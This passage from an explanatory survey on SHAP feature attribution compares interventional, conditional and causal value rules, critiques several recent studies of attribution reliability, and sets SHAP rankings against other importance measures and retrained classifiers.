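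In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) build the objection into their definition of a valid attribution. They count an attribution as valid only if the data distribution supports it, which rules out any method that mixes values from different rows. They concede that such methods can explain the model's behaviour across the whole input space, but say this has limited practical applications.

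That seems too dismissive. If the mail server stops filling in column c, an engineer needs to know whether the filter will still work. The interventional value of 0 correctly indicates that it will, while the conditional value of 0.58 suggests that it may not. Li and Ting's method can't help with this either, because it scores each column separately, by comparing how common the feature's value is in the predicted class and in the other classes. Since a and c have the same values in every row, they would always get the same score, whichever one the classifier reads.

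### Which question each rule answers

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither rule is right in general. The interventional rule is true to the model and the conditional rule is true to the data. (Two of the four researchers are Lundberg and Lee.)

Their clearest example uses health records of 25,535 Americans. A linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index to the list of features to be explained, interventional SHAP gave it no credit. Conditional SHAP gave it credit and reduced the credit of the model's four inputs because, like the copied column, body mass index is correlated with them, though imperfectly.

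Such credit can be useful, for example when a lender leaves a protected characteristic out of its model, because the characteristic's conditional value can show that other features stand in for it. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis could also find those features.

They then looked for a task that suited each rule. For the interventional one, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value under each rule and set up to ten of them to their means, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. No other ranking could have lowered them faster, because setting a feature to its mean in a linear model removes exactly its interventional SHAP value from the log-odds. The result also assumes that an applicant can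 change one feature without affecting the others, which may be impossible for features such as income and debt-to-income ratio.

One experiment with the conditional rule used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. The simulated drug response was the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and the model was a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. A lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and it may pick the wrong one. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 true genes, because it also gave credit to genes correlated with those the lasso had picked.

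Interventional SHAP on an elastic net, a regression that tends to share weight among correlated features, recovered about as many true genes as the conditional calculation. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. A biologist who doesn't care about one particular model may find it easier to change the model than the value function.

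Not everyone accepts this division of labour. Sundararajan and Najmi, in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, had already shown that different value functions give different Shapley values for the same prediction, and that conditional ones can give credit to irrelevant features. According to Chen and colleagues, Sundararajan and Najmi proposed an extra axiom, Dummy, which requires a feature to get zero if changing it never changes the classifier's output. Interventional SHAP satisfies Dummy and conditional SHAP doesn't. Chen and colleagues reply that the gene example shows why one may not want the axiom.

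Sundararajan and Najmi also object to any averaging over a background. Suppose the score is a + b, and 10% of emails have a = 1 and half have b = 1, independently. For an email with both, a gets 0.9 and b gets 0.5, although the formula treats them alike. They consider this a failure of symmetry, and it occurs under both rules. Janzing and colleagues answer that the unequal values make sense because a value further from its average does more to make the score unusual. Their answer is convincing if the question is why this email differs from the average one, but less so if the reader wants the weights in the formula.

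Kumar and colleagues go further in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. By Chen and colleagues' summary, they claim that having two approaches is an irreconcilable problem for Shapley values. The copied column supports part of this complaint, since someone who sees "SHAP value: 0.58" can't tell whether the classifier uses the column. But it doesn't show that either number is meaningless once the rule is stated. Sarpong and Commey similarly say of attribution methods in general that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

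A third rule also accounts for how features affect one another outside the program. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) bases attributions on a feature's total effect on the prediction, including its effect through other features. If somebody fills in column c by copying a, changing c doesn't change a or the prediction, so c gets 0, as under the interventional rule. If a is a copy of c, changing c also changes a, and the values match those from the conditional rule.

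| Rule | Question | Value of the unused column c |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | How does the score respond when someone sets this input to its value and leaves the other inputs alone? | 0 |
| Conditional | How much does learning this feature's value change the score one should expect? | 0.58 |
| Causal | How does the score respond when the feature changes in the world, along with everything it affects? | 0 if c is the copy, 0.58 if a is the copy |

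The interventional rule is better for determining whether a classifier's output depends on a feature, because it never gives credit to a column the classifier ignores. The conditional rule suits questions about how informative a feature is. Both rules still require checking the correlations, because interventional values may be computed from impossible inputs and conditional values may reflect the classifier's use of a correlated column.

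### Duplicate features in malware detection

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) applies these objections to programs that detect malicious Windows files. The detectors use features such as byte frequencies, the text strings in a file and the libraries it loads. Compressing or encrypting a file changes many of these features at once, so they are far from independent.

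Their first lemma states that if groups of features depend on one another, interventional SHAP evaluates the detector on combinations distributed differently from real files. This follows almost directly from the definition. The other three lemmas concern conditional SHAP:

- **Dilution by 1/m:** if m features each reveal the same hidden fact and the score depends on only one of them, all m get an equal share, so the feature in use keeps 1/m of its credit.
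- **Credit to unused proxies:** a feature that the detector ignores gets a nonzero value if it helps to predict the part of the score that comes from a feature in use.
- **Sign reversal:** the value of an ignored feature can change from positive to negative when the dataset changes, even though the detector stays the same.

The dilution lemma holds because whichever of the m features comes first in a random order reveals the hidden fact, and the others then add nothing. Each feature comes first with probability 1/m. The phishing email doesn't follow the lemma exactly, because its score also depends on the link. Halving 1.25 exactly would give the sender column 0.625, but the derivation above gave 0.58.

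For the other two lemmas, consider a filter whose score is simply a, so it ignores links. The conditional SHAP value of a link is then

$$\phi_b=\tfrac12\bigl[P(a=1\mid b=1)-P(a=1)\bigr].$$

If half of all emails come from unknown senders, but 90% of those with links do, the link gets ½(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2. At another company, where half of all emails also come from unknown senders but only 10% of those with links do, the link gets −0.2, even though the filter is the same. Mohseni and colleagues call this a failure, and it is one if the analyst wants to know how the filter uses links. But both numbers correctly describe what a link indicates about the score, because a link makes an unknown sender more likely at the first company and less likely at the second.

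The dilution lemma was tested by adding exact duplicates of features to EMBER-2018, a public dataset of features from Windows files. The tests used two kinds of tree ensemble, LightGBM and XGBoost, and both separated malicious from harmless files very well. In one LightGBM test, 20 features each received one duplicate. With two copies of each feature (m = 2), the lemma predicts that the originals lose 50% of their attribution. Their total fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5%, while the duplicates received 2.26.

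In a larger test with up to 100 duplicates, the average loss of attribution was 44.6% for LightGBM and 37.9% for XGBoost, although the detectors' accuracy did not change. The XGBoost results varied much more, and their median loss was 28.9%. Some groups of features lost over 80% of their attribution, and a few gained attribution.

The lemma is about features that the detector doesn't use, so how strongly the close match between 0.495 and 0.50 supports it depends on whether Mohseni and colleagues retrained the detectors after adding the duplicates. They describe the detectors as fixed and never mention retraining them. But they explain the LightGBM results by saying that additional copies enter "few or no splits", and the XGBoost results by how XGBoost chooses among identical columns when it makes a split. Trees grown before the duplicates were added could not split on them, so these explanations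 make sense only if the detectors were retrained.

In that case, the trees split on some of the copies, so SHAP correctly gave those copies credit. The experiment shows how tree-growing programs distribute their splits among identical columns, not that unused features receive credit. The results of the larger test also fit this reading. For a feature with ten duplicates, the lemma predicts a loss of 10/11, or 91%, but the LightGBM losses settled between 40% and 50%.

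The attributions also depend on the SHAP program, and the study doesn't name the one it used. Both variants of TreeSHAP give exactly zero to a column that no tree tests, so only an estimator of the conditional values could have moved credit to a duplicate that no tree tested.

Features can be more informative about the class together than separately even when they are independent. This weakens part of the evidence about dependence from Mohseni and colleagues, who report such groups of features in a newer dataset, EMBER-2024, and take them as a sign that interventional SHAP will create unrealistic files. Suppose two independent features are each present in half of all emails, and an email is phishing when exactly one of them is present. Neither feature alone helps predict the class, but both together determine it. All four combinations occur in real emails, so mixing the features creates nothing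 unrealistic. The correlations that the study measured in EMBER-2018 and in a third dataset, BODMAS, are better evidence for its first lemma.

The body mass index example is clearer evidence that conditional SHAP gives credit to unused features, because Chen and colleagues trained the model without that column. For the malware detectors, counting the splits on each duplicate column would show which ones the trees use.

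## When SHAP rankings agree with other importance measures on the same classifier

Besides using SHAP, an analyst can rank a classifier's features by the coefficients of a linear model, by how often a tree ensemble tests each feature, or by how much shuffling each feature's values increases the error. These rankings often differ for the same classifier, usually because they measure different things rather than because one is wrong.

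| Measure | What it measures | Information it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | Average size of the feature's share of the score | The function and background data |
| Coefficient | Change in a linear score per unit of the feature | The function |
| Split count | Number of tests on the feature in the trees | The tree structure that training produced |
| Gain | Total reduction in training error from the splits on the feature | Training history, including the training labels |
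| Permutation importance | Increase in error after shuffling the feature's values | The function and labelled data |
| LIME | Slopes of a linear model fitted around one input | The function |
| Gradient methods | Slope of the score at or near one input, sometimes multiplied by the feature's value | The function, if it has slopes |
| Minimal logical explanation | A set of feature values that guarantees the prediction and has no unnecessary members | The function |

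### Linear and additive scores

Suppose the score is linear, with a coefficient w_j for each feature, and let μ_j be the average of feature j in the background data. Learning feature j changes the expected interventional score by the same amount in every coalition, so that amount is its SHAP value:

$$\phi_j = w_j(x_j-\mu_j),\qquad \mathbb{E}|\phi_j| = |w_j|\;\mathbb{E}|x_j-\mu_j|.$$

The last factor is the feature's mean absolute deviation. Suppose a phishing classifier adds 0.1 to the log-odds for each recipient and 2 for a link. The number of recipients has a mean absolute deviation of 20, and half of all emails contain a link, so the link's deviation is 0.5. The mean absolute SHAP value is then 2.0 for recipients and 1.0 for the link, so recipients rank higher even though the link has the larger coefficient.

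A coefficient depends on its feature's units. If the classifier counted recipients in tens, the coefficient would be 1 and the mean absolute deviation 2, but the mean absolute SHAP would still be 2.0. The rankings by coefficient size and by mean absolute SHAP are certain to match only if all features have the same mean absolute deviation.

Many analysts standardise the features first, which multiplies each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation. This removes the units, but rare features still rank differently by coefficient than by SHAP value. The attachment and the greeting from the section on summary plots have standardised coefficients of 0.40 and 0.20, but mean absolute SHAP values of 0.08 and 0.20.

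The linear formula is also a good test of SHAP software. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, wrote their own KernelSHAP program and checked its results for a logistic regression against the formula. The largest error in log-odds was below 0.000005.

An additive score replaces each linear term with a function g_j of one feature, which may be curved. The same argument gives

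$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)],$$

so each SHAP value is the feature's own effect, centred on its average.

To calculate permutation importance for an additive model that predicts a quantity, one shuffles feature j, which replaces g_j(x_j) with the effect of a value from a random row. If the model's errors are uncorrelated with the feature's effect, the mean squared error rises by twice the variance of g_j, or equivalently twice the variance of the feature's SHAP values. Permutation importance therefore ranks features by the variance of their SHAP values rather than by their average absolute size. The two rankings match if the features' effects differ in size but have distributions of the same shape.

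Classifiers show a similar difference. Suppose an email's score is −2, plus 4 if it has an attachment and 0.4 if it has an impersonal greeting, and the resulting probabilities are correct. Shuffling the attachment column raises the log loss by 0.030 and shuffling the greeting column raises it by 0.005, which is the reverse of their SHAP order. With accuracy instead of log loss, the greeting's permutation importance is exactly zero, because the greeting never moves an email's probability across one half.

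### Slopes and contributions

LIME and gradient methods explain single predictions. For a linear score, the plain gradient is the coefficient w_j for every input. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, gives the same number, and so does LIME if its regression has no penalty on large coefficients. Gradient × Input gives w_j x_j. Integrated Gradients gives w_j times the difference between x_j and the feature's value in a reference input, so it equals Gradient × Input if the reference is zero and interventional SHAP if the reference is the mean.

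Take an email with a link and 35 recipients, where the average is 30 recipients:

| Method | Recipients | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME | 0.1 | 2 |
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients from zero | 3.5 | 2 |
| SHAP, Integrated Gradients from the mean | 0.5 | 1 |

All these numbers correctly describe the same formula. A slope measures how much the score changes when a feature changes slightly, while a SHAP value measures how much the feature's value in this email moves the score relative to the background. In a linear model, a feature at its background average therefore has a SHAP value of zero, however steep its slope.

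When the classifier's score is a curved function of the features, attributions also depend on which inputs a method runs the classifier on. LIME creates artificial inputs around the one it explains, and Li and Ting note that it ignores the data distribution when doing so. SHAP uses mixtures of that input and background examples, which can lie much further away. If the score is flat near the input and steep elsewhere, LIME can give a feature a slope near zero while SHAP gives it a large attribution.

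### Interactions and dependence

If two attribution methods fill in missing features in the same way and explain the same quantity, their values for a feature can differ only by a weighted sum of the interactions that include it. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) prove this in *GRANITE* and compare three ways of crediting a feature: its effect when no other feature is known, its effect when all the others are known, and the Shapley value, which averages its effect over coalitions of the other features.

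Their example has the score 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄. The first feature is normally distributed around 0, the second and third are −1 or 1 with equal chance, and the fourth varies around the third. For an input with x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1.2, interventional filling gives these values:

| Feature | No other feature known | Shapley average | All others known |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
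| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₄ | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The interaction adds 3 to the score. The first column omits it, SHAP splits it between the two features, and the last column credits each feature with all of it, so x₁ moves from the bottom of the ranking in the first column to the top in the last. Permutation importance resembles the last column because it changes one feature while the others keep their values.

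Herbinger and colleagues propose dividing the data into regions in which interactions have little effect. If x₂ is always 1, for example, the term 3x₁x₂ becomes 3x₁ and all three methods give x₁ the same value. The phishing data can be divided by whether the sender is known, so that the score becomes 2b for emails from unknown senders and −1 for emails from known ones. But dividing the data also changes the background, so the new values compare an email with others in its region rather than with all email.

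When features are dependent, two methods also differ if one uses conditional filling and the other interventional, as the previous section showed for SHAP. In this example, learning that x₄ is 1.2 raises the expected value of x₃ from 0 to 0.83, so the conditional effect of x₄ when no other feature is known is 3.23 instead of 2.4.

Dependence between features also affects comparisons between interventional SHAP and permutation importance. Suppose a linear model splits one weight equally between two identical columns. Each column then has half the original SHAP value but only a quarter of the original permutation importance, because squared error grows with the square of the change in the prediction. Adding the two columns' scores therefore gives the original SHAP value but only half the original permutation importance.

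### Gain and split counts

*midr* (2025) defines gain for tree ensembles as the total reduction in node impurity from all splits on a feature. For a classification tree, impurity measures how mixed the classes are among the training rows that reach a node. For a tree that predicts a quantity, impurity is usually the variance of that quantity.

Gain is closely related to SHAP in the special case where the features are independent and a tree exactly reproduces a sum of functions g_j, each depending only on feature j. A split on feature j then reduces only the variance that comes from g_j, whatever splits came before it. Feature j's total gain is therefore the variance of g_j, which is also the variance of its SHAP values.

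With dependent or interacting features, gain depends on the order of the tests. Recall the phishing data in which the sender and link features agree in 80% of emails. Two trees can give every email the same score while testing the features in opposite orders. If each tree learned the score directly, the measures would be:

| Measure | Sender | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute interventional SHAP, either tree | 1.00 | 0.50 |
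| Gain, sender tested first | 1.69 | 0.32 |
| Gain, link tested first | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Split count, sender tested first | 1 | 1 |
| Split count, link tested first | 2 | 1 |

The first test's importance includes the variance it removes by predicting the other feature. Testing the sender first splits the emails into groups with average scores of −1 and 1.6, which reduces the variance by 1.69 and leaves only 0.32 for the link. Testing the link first reverses the ranking, although each email's score stays the same.

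A program that always chooses the best split would test the sender first. A random forest considers only a random subset of features at each split, so it would grow both kinds of tree and average their gains. The example shows that gain can rank features in the opposite order from SHAP, but not how often this happens in trained ensembles.

Split counts are even less comparable with SHAP, because they ignore how much each split changes the score. A yes/no feature needs at most one split on any path, while a continuous feature with a smooth effect needs many, even if the effect is small. *XALIGN* (2026) similarly distinguishes rule counts, which measure how much a model relies on a feature to separate the classes, from attributions, which measure how far the feature moves a prediction towards or away from one class.

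### Features the classifier has overfitted

SHAP uses no labels, so it can't distinguish a useful pattern from one the classifier learned by chance. Suppose odd message numbers happened to be more common among the phishing emails in a small training set, so the classifier adds 1 to the log-odds of phishing for an odd number and subtracts 1 for an even one. If half of all message numbers are odd, this feature's mean absolute SHAP value is 1.0 on both the training emails and new ones, as high as the sender's in the original phishing example.

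In new emails, the message number is unrelated to the other features and to phishing. Shuffling it leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the expected error stays the same under any loss. Permutation importance is therefore zero, apart from sampling error. On the training emails, it is positive because shuffling removes the coincidental pattern that the classifier learned. Gain is also positive because it is computed from the training labels.

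Both results are correct, because the message number changes the classifier's scores without helping it predict phishing. A high SHAP rank with a permutation importance near zero on new data is a good reason to suspect overfitting. But shuffling a useful feature can also leave accuracy unchanged if doing so rarely moves a prediction across the threshold, so log loss is the better metric for this check.

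### Overlap and rank correlation

Studies of agreement need a way to compare two rankings. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, based theirs on interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 21 had seen explanation methods disagree, and 24 said that the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable. What mattered to them was which features came out on top, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures:

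- **Feature agreement:** the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common.
- **Rank agreement:** the share of the top k that both explanations also put in the same position.
- **Sign agreement:** the share of the top k that both explanations include with the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement:** the share of the top k with both the same position and the same sign.
- **Rank correlation:** Spearman's correlation between the positions of all chosen features.
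- **Pairwise rank agreement:** the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

Top-k overlap can look high by chance. Two random sets of k features out of d share k/d of their members on average. With the top five of seven features, that is 71%, and the overlap can't fall below 60%. The cut-off also matters, since a tiny difference in importance between the fifth and sixth features can change the set. Some studies use the Jaccard similarity instead, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in at least one set. Two top-five sets that share three features have an overlap of 60% but a Jaccard similarity of 43%.

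Rank agreement is strict because it counts a feature only if both explanations rank it in the same position. If one explanation ranks the top five features A, B, C, D, E and the other ranks them F, A, B, C, D, they share four of the five, but their rank agreement is zero because each shared feature is one place lower in the second ranking.

Rank correlation has the opposite weakness, because it gives the same weight to every position. For n features whose positions differ by d_i, it is

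$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Two rankings can be highly correlated and still disagree about the most important features. With 47 features, reversing the top five and leaving the rest in place still gives a correlation of 0.998. Balfaqih and Arief compared SHAP rankings from different models on freight data with that many features. The correlations were between 0.83 and 0.98, but the average Jaccard similarity of the top fives was only 0.44. Features that hardly matter can also lower the correlation if their order is mostly noise.

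*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) reports high correlations between SHAP and another method, which divides a score into separate terms for single features and their interactions. Across five datasets, the average correlations for three SHAP programs were between 0.91 and 0.93. The lowest value was 0.76, for TreeSHAP on bicycle-rental data. According to the paper, these figures concern global rankings and don't show that the values for single predictions agree.

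### LIME, gradients and SHAP on real data

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on criminal-record data with seven features, credit data with twenty features, news articles and photographs. On the criminal-record data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The linear formulas predict this pattern, since the first pair measures slopes and the second multiplies slopes by distances. Part of the "disagreement problem" therefore arises because different quantities are all called "importance".

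Disagreement was greater on the text, where most rank agreements for the top eleven words were below 0.1. This is partly because rank agreement is a strict measure, but disagreement was also severe on the other five measures. On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95, probably because both methods treated the same image patches as features and fitted a linear model to the classifier's output.

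Krishna and colleagues surveyed users of explanation methods about what they do when the methods disagree. In 86% of the responses, users either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Participants who chose one method over another often chose KernelSHAP, but its popularity isn't evidence that it is accurate.

Two methods can also rank features differently while both identifying influential ones. Balfaqih and Arief trained six classifiers to predict whether medical shipments would travel by air or by surface, then replaced each method's top five features with their averages. The predicted probabilities changed by an average of 18.3 percentage points for SHAP's top five, 16.3 for LIME's, and 4.7 for random features. The result held when they used values from random rows instead of averages. These findings don't show that SHAP and LIME had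 the same top five features, because different sets of features can have large effects.

### A comparison on relational databases

Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, compared four attribution methods on models that make predictions from several linked tables. They used databases about clinical trials, physics papers, Formula 1 races and social events, with 21 to 140 columns each. For each database, they trained two types of neural network on each of two tasks, one classification and one regression.

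The simplest method, single-column ablation, replaces one column with its mean or most frequent value and measures the average absolute change in the predictions. Two others estimate Shapley values, one by permutation sampling and the other with KernelSHAP. The fourth, mask learning, searches for a small set of columns that is enough to preserve the predictions.

On the regression tasks, ablation and the two Shapley methods gave very similar rankings, while mask learning often differed. All the methods agreed less on the classification tasks. One likely reason is that the classification scores were probabilities, and converting log-odds to probabilities creates interactions between columns. Explaining the log-odds of the same networks would test this.

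Levi-Yosefi and colleagues conclude that ablation can often replace Shapley values and takes much less computation. Ablation was typically 9.3 times as fast as KernelSHAP, which was 37 times as fast as permutation sampling. Their advice is sensible for the Shapley values they compute, but those differ from the mean absolute SHAP values in a summary plot. Their method divides the average absolute change in predictions over the whole dataset among the features, so effects with opposite signs can cancel before the division.

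Suppose a model predicts x₁ − x₂, both features are 1 in every row, and the replacement value is 0. Mean absolute SHAP and ablation both give each feature an importance of 1. In the dataset-wide game, removing either feature alone shifts the predictions by 1, but removing both leaves them unchanged. Each feature therefore contributes 1 when removed first and −1 when removed second, so both get a Shapley value of 0.

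Their similarity measure also complicates the result. It adds up the differences between columns' positions in two rankings, gives all columns outside the top k the same average position, and divides by the total for two top-k sets with no columns in common. When k includes every column, both sets contain the same columns, so even a fully reversed ranking scores 0.5 and two random rankings score about 0.67. Part of the rise in agreement at larger k may therefore come from the formula. The contrast between regression and classification is more convincing because it appeared at every k.

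The two Shapley methods sometimes disagreed on the lower-ranked columns. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues attribute this to the methods' different ways of estimating the values, but both methods estimate the same quantity, so the disagreement must be estimation error. The researchers stopped permutation sampling once its running averages barely changed from hour to hour. Running averages change more slowly as samples accumulate, so small changes don't prove that the estimates are accurate.

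### A comparison with minimal logical explanations

*Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) compares TreeSHAP with VoTE-XAI, a program that finds abductive explanations, the minimal sufficient sets of features described in an earlier section. VoTE-XAI starts with every feature fixed at its current value and frees them one at a time, fixing a feature again if freeing it means the prediction is no longer guaranteed. The features still fixed at the end form the explanation.

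Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani trained XGBoost classifiers on three sets of attacks on mobile networks, with 92, 478 and 83 features, and explained 268 correct alerts. SHAP gave positive values to 20–25, 59–90 and 16–20 features per alert. Minimal explanations from the logical method contained 6–15, 27–41 and 4–6 features. This comparison favours the logical method, because they counted every positive SHAP value, however small.

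Every feature that SHAP ranked at the top also appeared in minimal explanations, but many features that were common in minimal explanations had SHAP values near zero. For one kind of port scan, the total number of bytes appeared in about 92% of the minimal explanations but had an average SHAP value of about zero. For one kind of flood attack, the two methods agreed on the shortest gap between forward packets, which appeared in 93% of the minimal explanations and had a SHAP value of about 0.8.

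Such differences can arise because a guarantee must cover every possible value, while SHAP averages over the values in the data. Suppose a classifier raises an alert unless a connection carries more bytes than 99.9% of connections do. For an ordinary connection, the byte count has a SHAP value of only 0.001 for the decision. It is still part of every minimal explanation, because a high enough byte count would cancel the alert.

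A feature appears in every minimal explanation exactly when changing that feature alone could change the decision. If no such change existed, fixing all the other features would guarantee the decision, so at least one minimal explanation would leave the feature out. A frequency of 100% therefore means that the decision depends on the feature, even if its SHAP value is small, although this measure has the same limitations as logical relevance.

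Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani count it in VoTE-XAI's favour that some features it found, such as the timing of a connection's opening handshake, are known signs of attack. This is evidence that the features are relevant to security, but not that they influence this classifier's scores. Létoffé and colleagues' nuSHAP also ranks features very differently from SHAP on real data.

### Conditions for agreement

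The conditions in this table refer to interventional SHAP.

| Measure | When it agrees with SHAP | A case where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | The score is linear and all features have the same mean absolute deviation | Coefficients of 0.1 and 2 with deviations of 20 and 0.5 |
| Split count | No general condition | Two trees with equal scores, where the sender has one split or two |
| Gain | The features are independent, their effects are additive and similarly distributed, and the tree fits no noise | The phishing tree that tests the link first |
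| Permutation importance | The effects are additive and similarly distributed, and the model's errors are unrelated to them | An overfitted message number, on new emails |
| LIME | The score is linear and one multiplies each slope by the feature's distance from its mean | A feature at its average value, with a steep slope but a SHAP value of zero |
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | As for LIME | As for LIME |
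| Gradient × Input | The score is linear and every feature has a mean of zero | 35 recipients and a link, where it ranks recipients first and SHAP ranks the link first |
| Integrated Gradients | The score is linear and the reference input is the mean | The same email, with a reference input of zero |
| Single-column ablation | The score is additive, and the replacement value has the feature's average effect | An interaction that gives x₁ 3 under ablation and 1.5 under SHAP |
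| Minimal logical explanation | No general condition, though top SHAP features often appear in it | A byte count that could cancel an alert but almost never does |

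## When SHAP rankings agree across retrained or different classifiers

A SHAP ranking that agrees with other importance measures on one classifier may still change for a classifier retrained with a new random seed, built with a different learning program or trained on another company's data. A fair comparison explains the same output for the same cases, with the same background data and SHAP algorithm, and uses enough samples to keep the estimator's noise small. If the ranking still changes, the classifiers differ, and each ranking can be correct for its own classifier.

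### Equally accurate classifiers that use different features

Suppose emails can have two warning signs, an unknown sender and a newly registered web domain. Each sign appears in half of all emails, and in 90% of emails the signs are either both present or both absent. Phishing accounts for 90% of emails with both signs, 50% of those with exactly one, and 10% of those with neither.

| Classifier | Score in log-odds | Accuracy | Mean absolute SHAP of sender | Mean absolute SHAP of domain |
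|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender only | 1.82 or −1.82 | 86% | 1.82 | 0 |
| Domain only | 1.82 or −1.82 | 86% | 0 | 1.82 |
| Both columns | 2.20, 0 or −2.20 | 86% | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The three classifiers are equally accurate because the columns differ only in emails where any guess is right half the time. SHAP ranks the sender first for one classifier and the domain first for another, and both rankings are correct. If the domain column stopped working, the sender-only classifier's predictions would not change.

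Chance can decide whether training produces a model that uses the sender column or one that uses the domain column. Of 1,000 training emails, about 100 have exactly one sign, and only these distinguish the two columns. If the sender column matches the true label in 53 of them and the domain column in the other 47, a program that can use only one column picks the sender column. With another sample, it could easily pick the domain column. Researchers call the existence of many different models with nearly the same accuracy the Rashomon effect.

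### Why one ranking can't fit every retrained model

In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear (strongly correlated). They call a ranking faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has a larger attribution in that model, stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and complete if it orders every pair of features without ties.

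The proof requires two models whose attributions rank a pair of features in opposite orders, such as the sender-only and domain-only classifiers. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first. If it puts the sender first, stability requires the same order for both models. But the domain-only classifier gives the domain the larger attribution, so the ranking is not faithful to that classifier. Similarly, a ranking that puts the domain first is not faithful to the sender-only classifier.

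The argument is valid, but it shows little more than that one fixed list can't match two different lists. It doesn't use Shapley's formula or correlation between features. Correlation matters only because it makes models with different rankings likely. Someone explaining one particular filter doesn't need stability, since a separate ranking for each model can be both faithful and complete. The result is a problem for people who present one model's ranking as a fact about the data, or about every model that might replace the current one.

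Caraker and colleagues also checked their theory with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. This shows that their conclusions follow from their assumptions, but not that trained models satisfy those assumptions.

### How often retraining reverses a pair

To measure how common reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. A pair's flip rate is the share of models that rank it in the less common order, so it can't exceed 50%. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%, and 52 datasets (68%) were unstable by this definition.

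Because one pair is enough, datasets with many features have more chances to qualify. Of the datasets with fewer than 20 features, 35% qualified, compared with 93% of those with 20 or more. The pair may also consist of two features that hardly affect the score. The 68% is therefore not the probability that retraining changes the most important feature, although the preprint's introduction presents it that way.

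Caraker and colleagues call 68% a lower bound because 20 models can miss a pair whose true flip rate is slightly above 10%. But chance can also push a pair's observed flip rate above 10% when its true rate is lower. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of appearing in the less common order in at least three of 20 models, and a dataset can have hundreds of such pairs.

Their most striking example comes from a dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 features. The features "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 XGBoost models, this pair's flip rate was 48%, close to the 50% expected if their order were random. Each model had its own split into training and test data, so this figure mixes the effects of the seed, the training rows and the explained cases. With one fixed split, the share of all feature pairs with a flip rate above 10% fell from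 37% to 23%.

Changing the seed has no effect if training makes no random choices. When XGBoost used every row and column for every tree, all 50 models gave identical rankings. XGBoost does this by default, so the preprint's sample code, which changes only the seed, would train the same model 25 times. A stability check is useful only if the models are trained with random subsampling or on newly drawn data.

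Neural networks on the tumour data varied more than XGBoost, with 87% of pairs above the 10% threshold. Repeating KernelSHAP on one fixed network, with 50 new background rows each time, put only 11% of pairs above the threshold, so most of the variation came from the networks rather than from KernelSHAP.

### Is attribution proportional to use?

Caraker and colleagues also predict how unequal the attributions of two correlated features become within one model. For this, they assume that a feature's attribution is proportional to how often the model uses it:

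$$\varphi_j(f) = c(f)\,n_j(f).$$

In a tree ensemble, n_j(f) is the number of splits on feature j, and c(f) is the same for every feature in model f. XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. If the first tree uses one of two correlated features, it removes much of the signal they share and leaves less for the other to explain. For two features with a correlation of ρ, the derivation gives the first feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the second. Its attribution is larger by the same factor, because the derivation assumes that attribution is proportional to the number of splits.

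The assumption fails even for the phishing tree. If the tree tests the sender first, it splits once on each feature, yet the sender's mean absolute SHAP value is twice the link's.

Caraker and colleagues tested the assumption on the tumour data by dividing each feature's mean absolute SHAP value by its number of splits. If the two were exactly proportional, this ratio would be the same for every feature in a model. Its standard deviation was 35% of its mean for trees with a single split and 66% for trees of depth six. At depth six, a ratio one standard deviation above the mean is almost five times as large as a ratio one standard deviation below it.

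The formula also overstates the difference in splits. For a correlation of 0.9, it predicts a ratio of 5.3, but the ratios measured in simulated data ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. Caraker and colleagues fit a correction and describe the predictions as order-of-magnitude estimates. These errors don't affect the impossibility proof, which doesn't use the assumption.

### Averaging over many models

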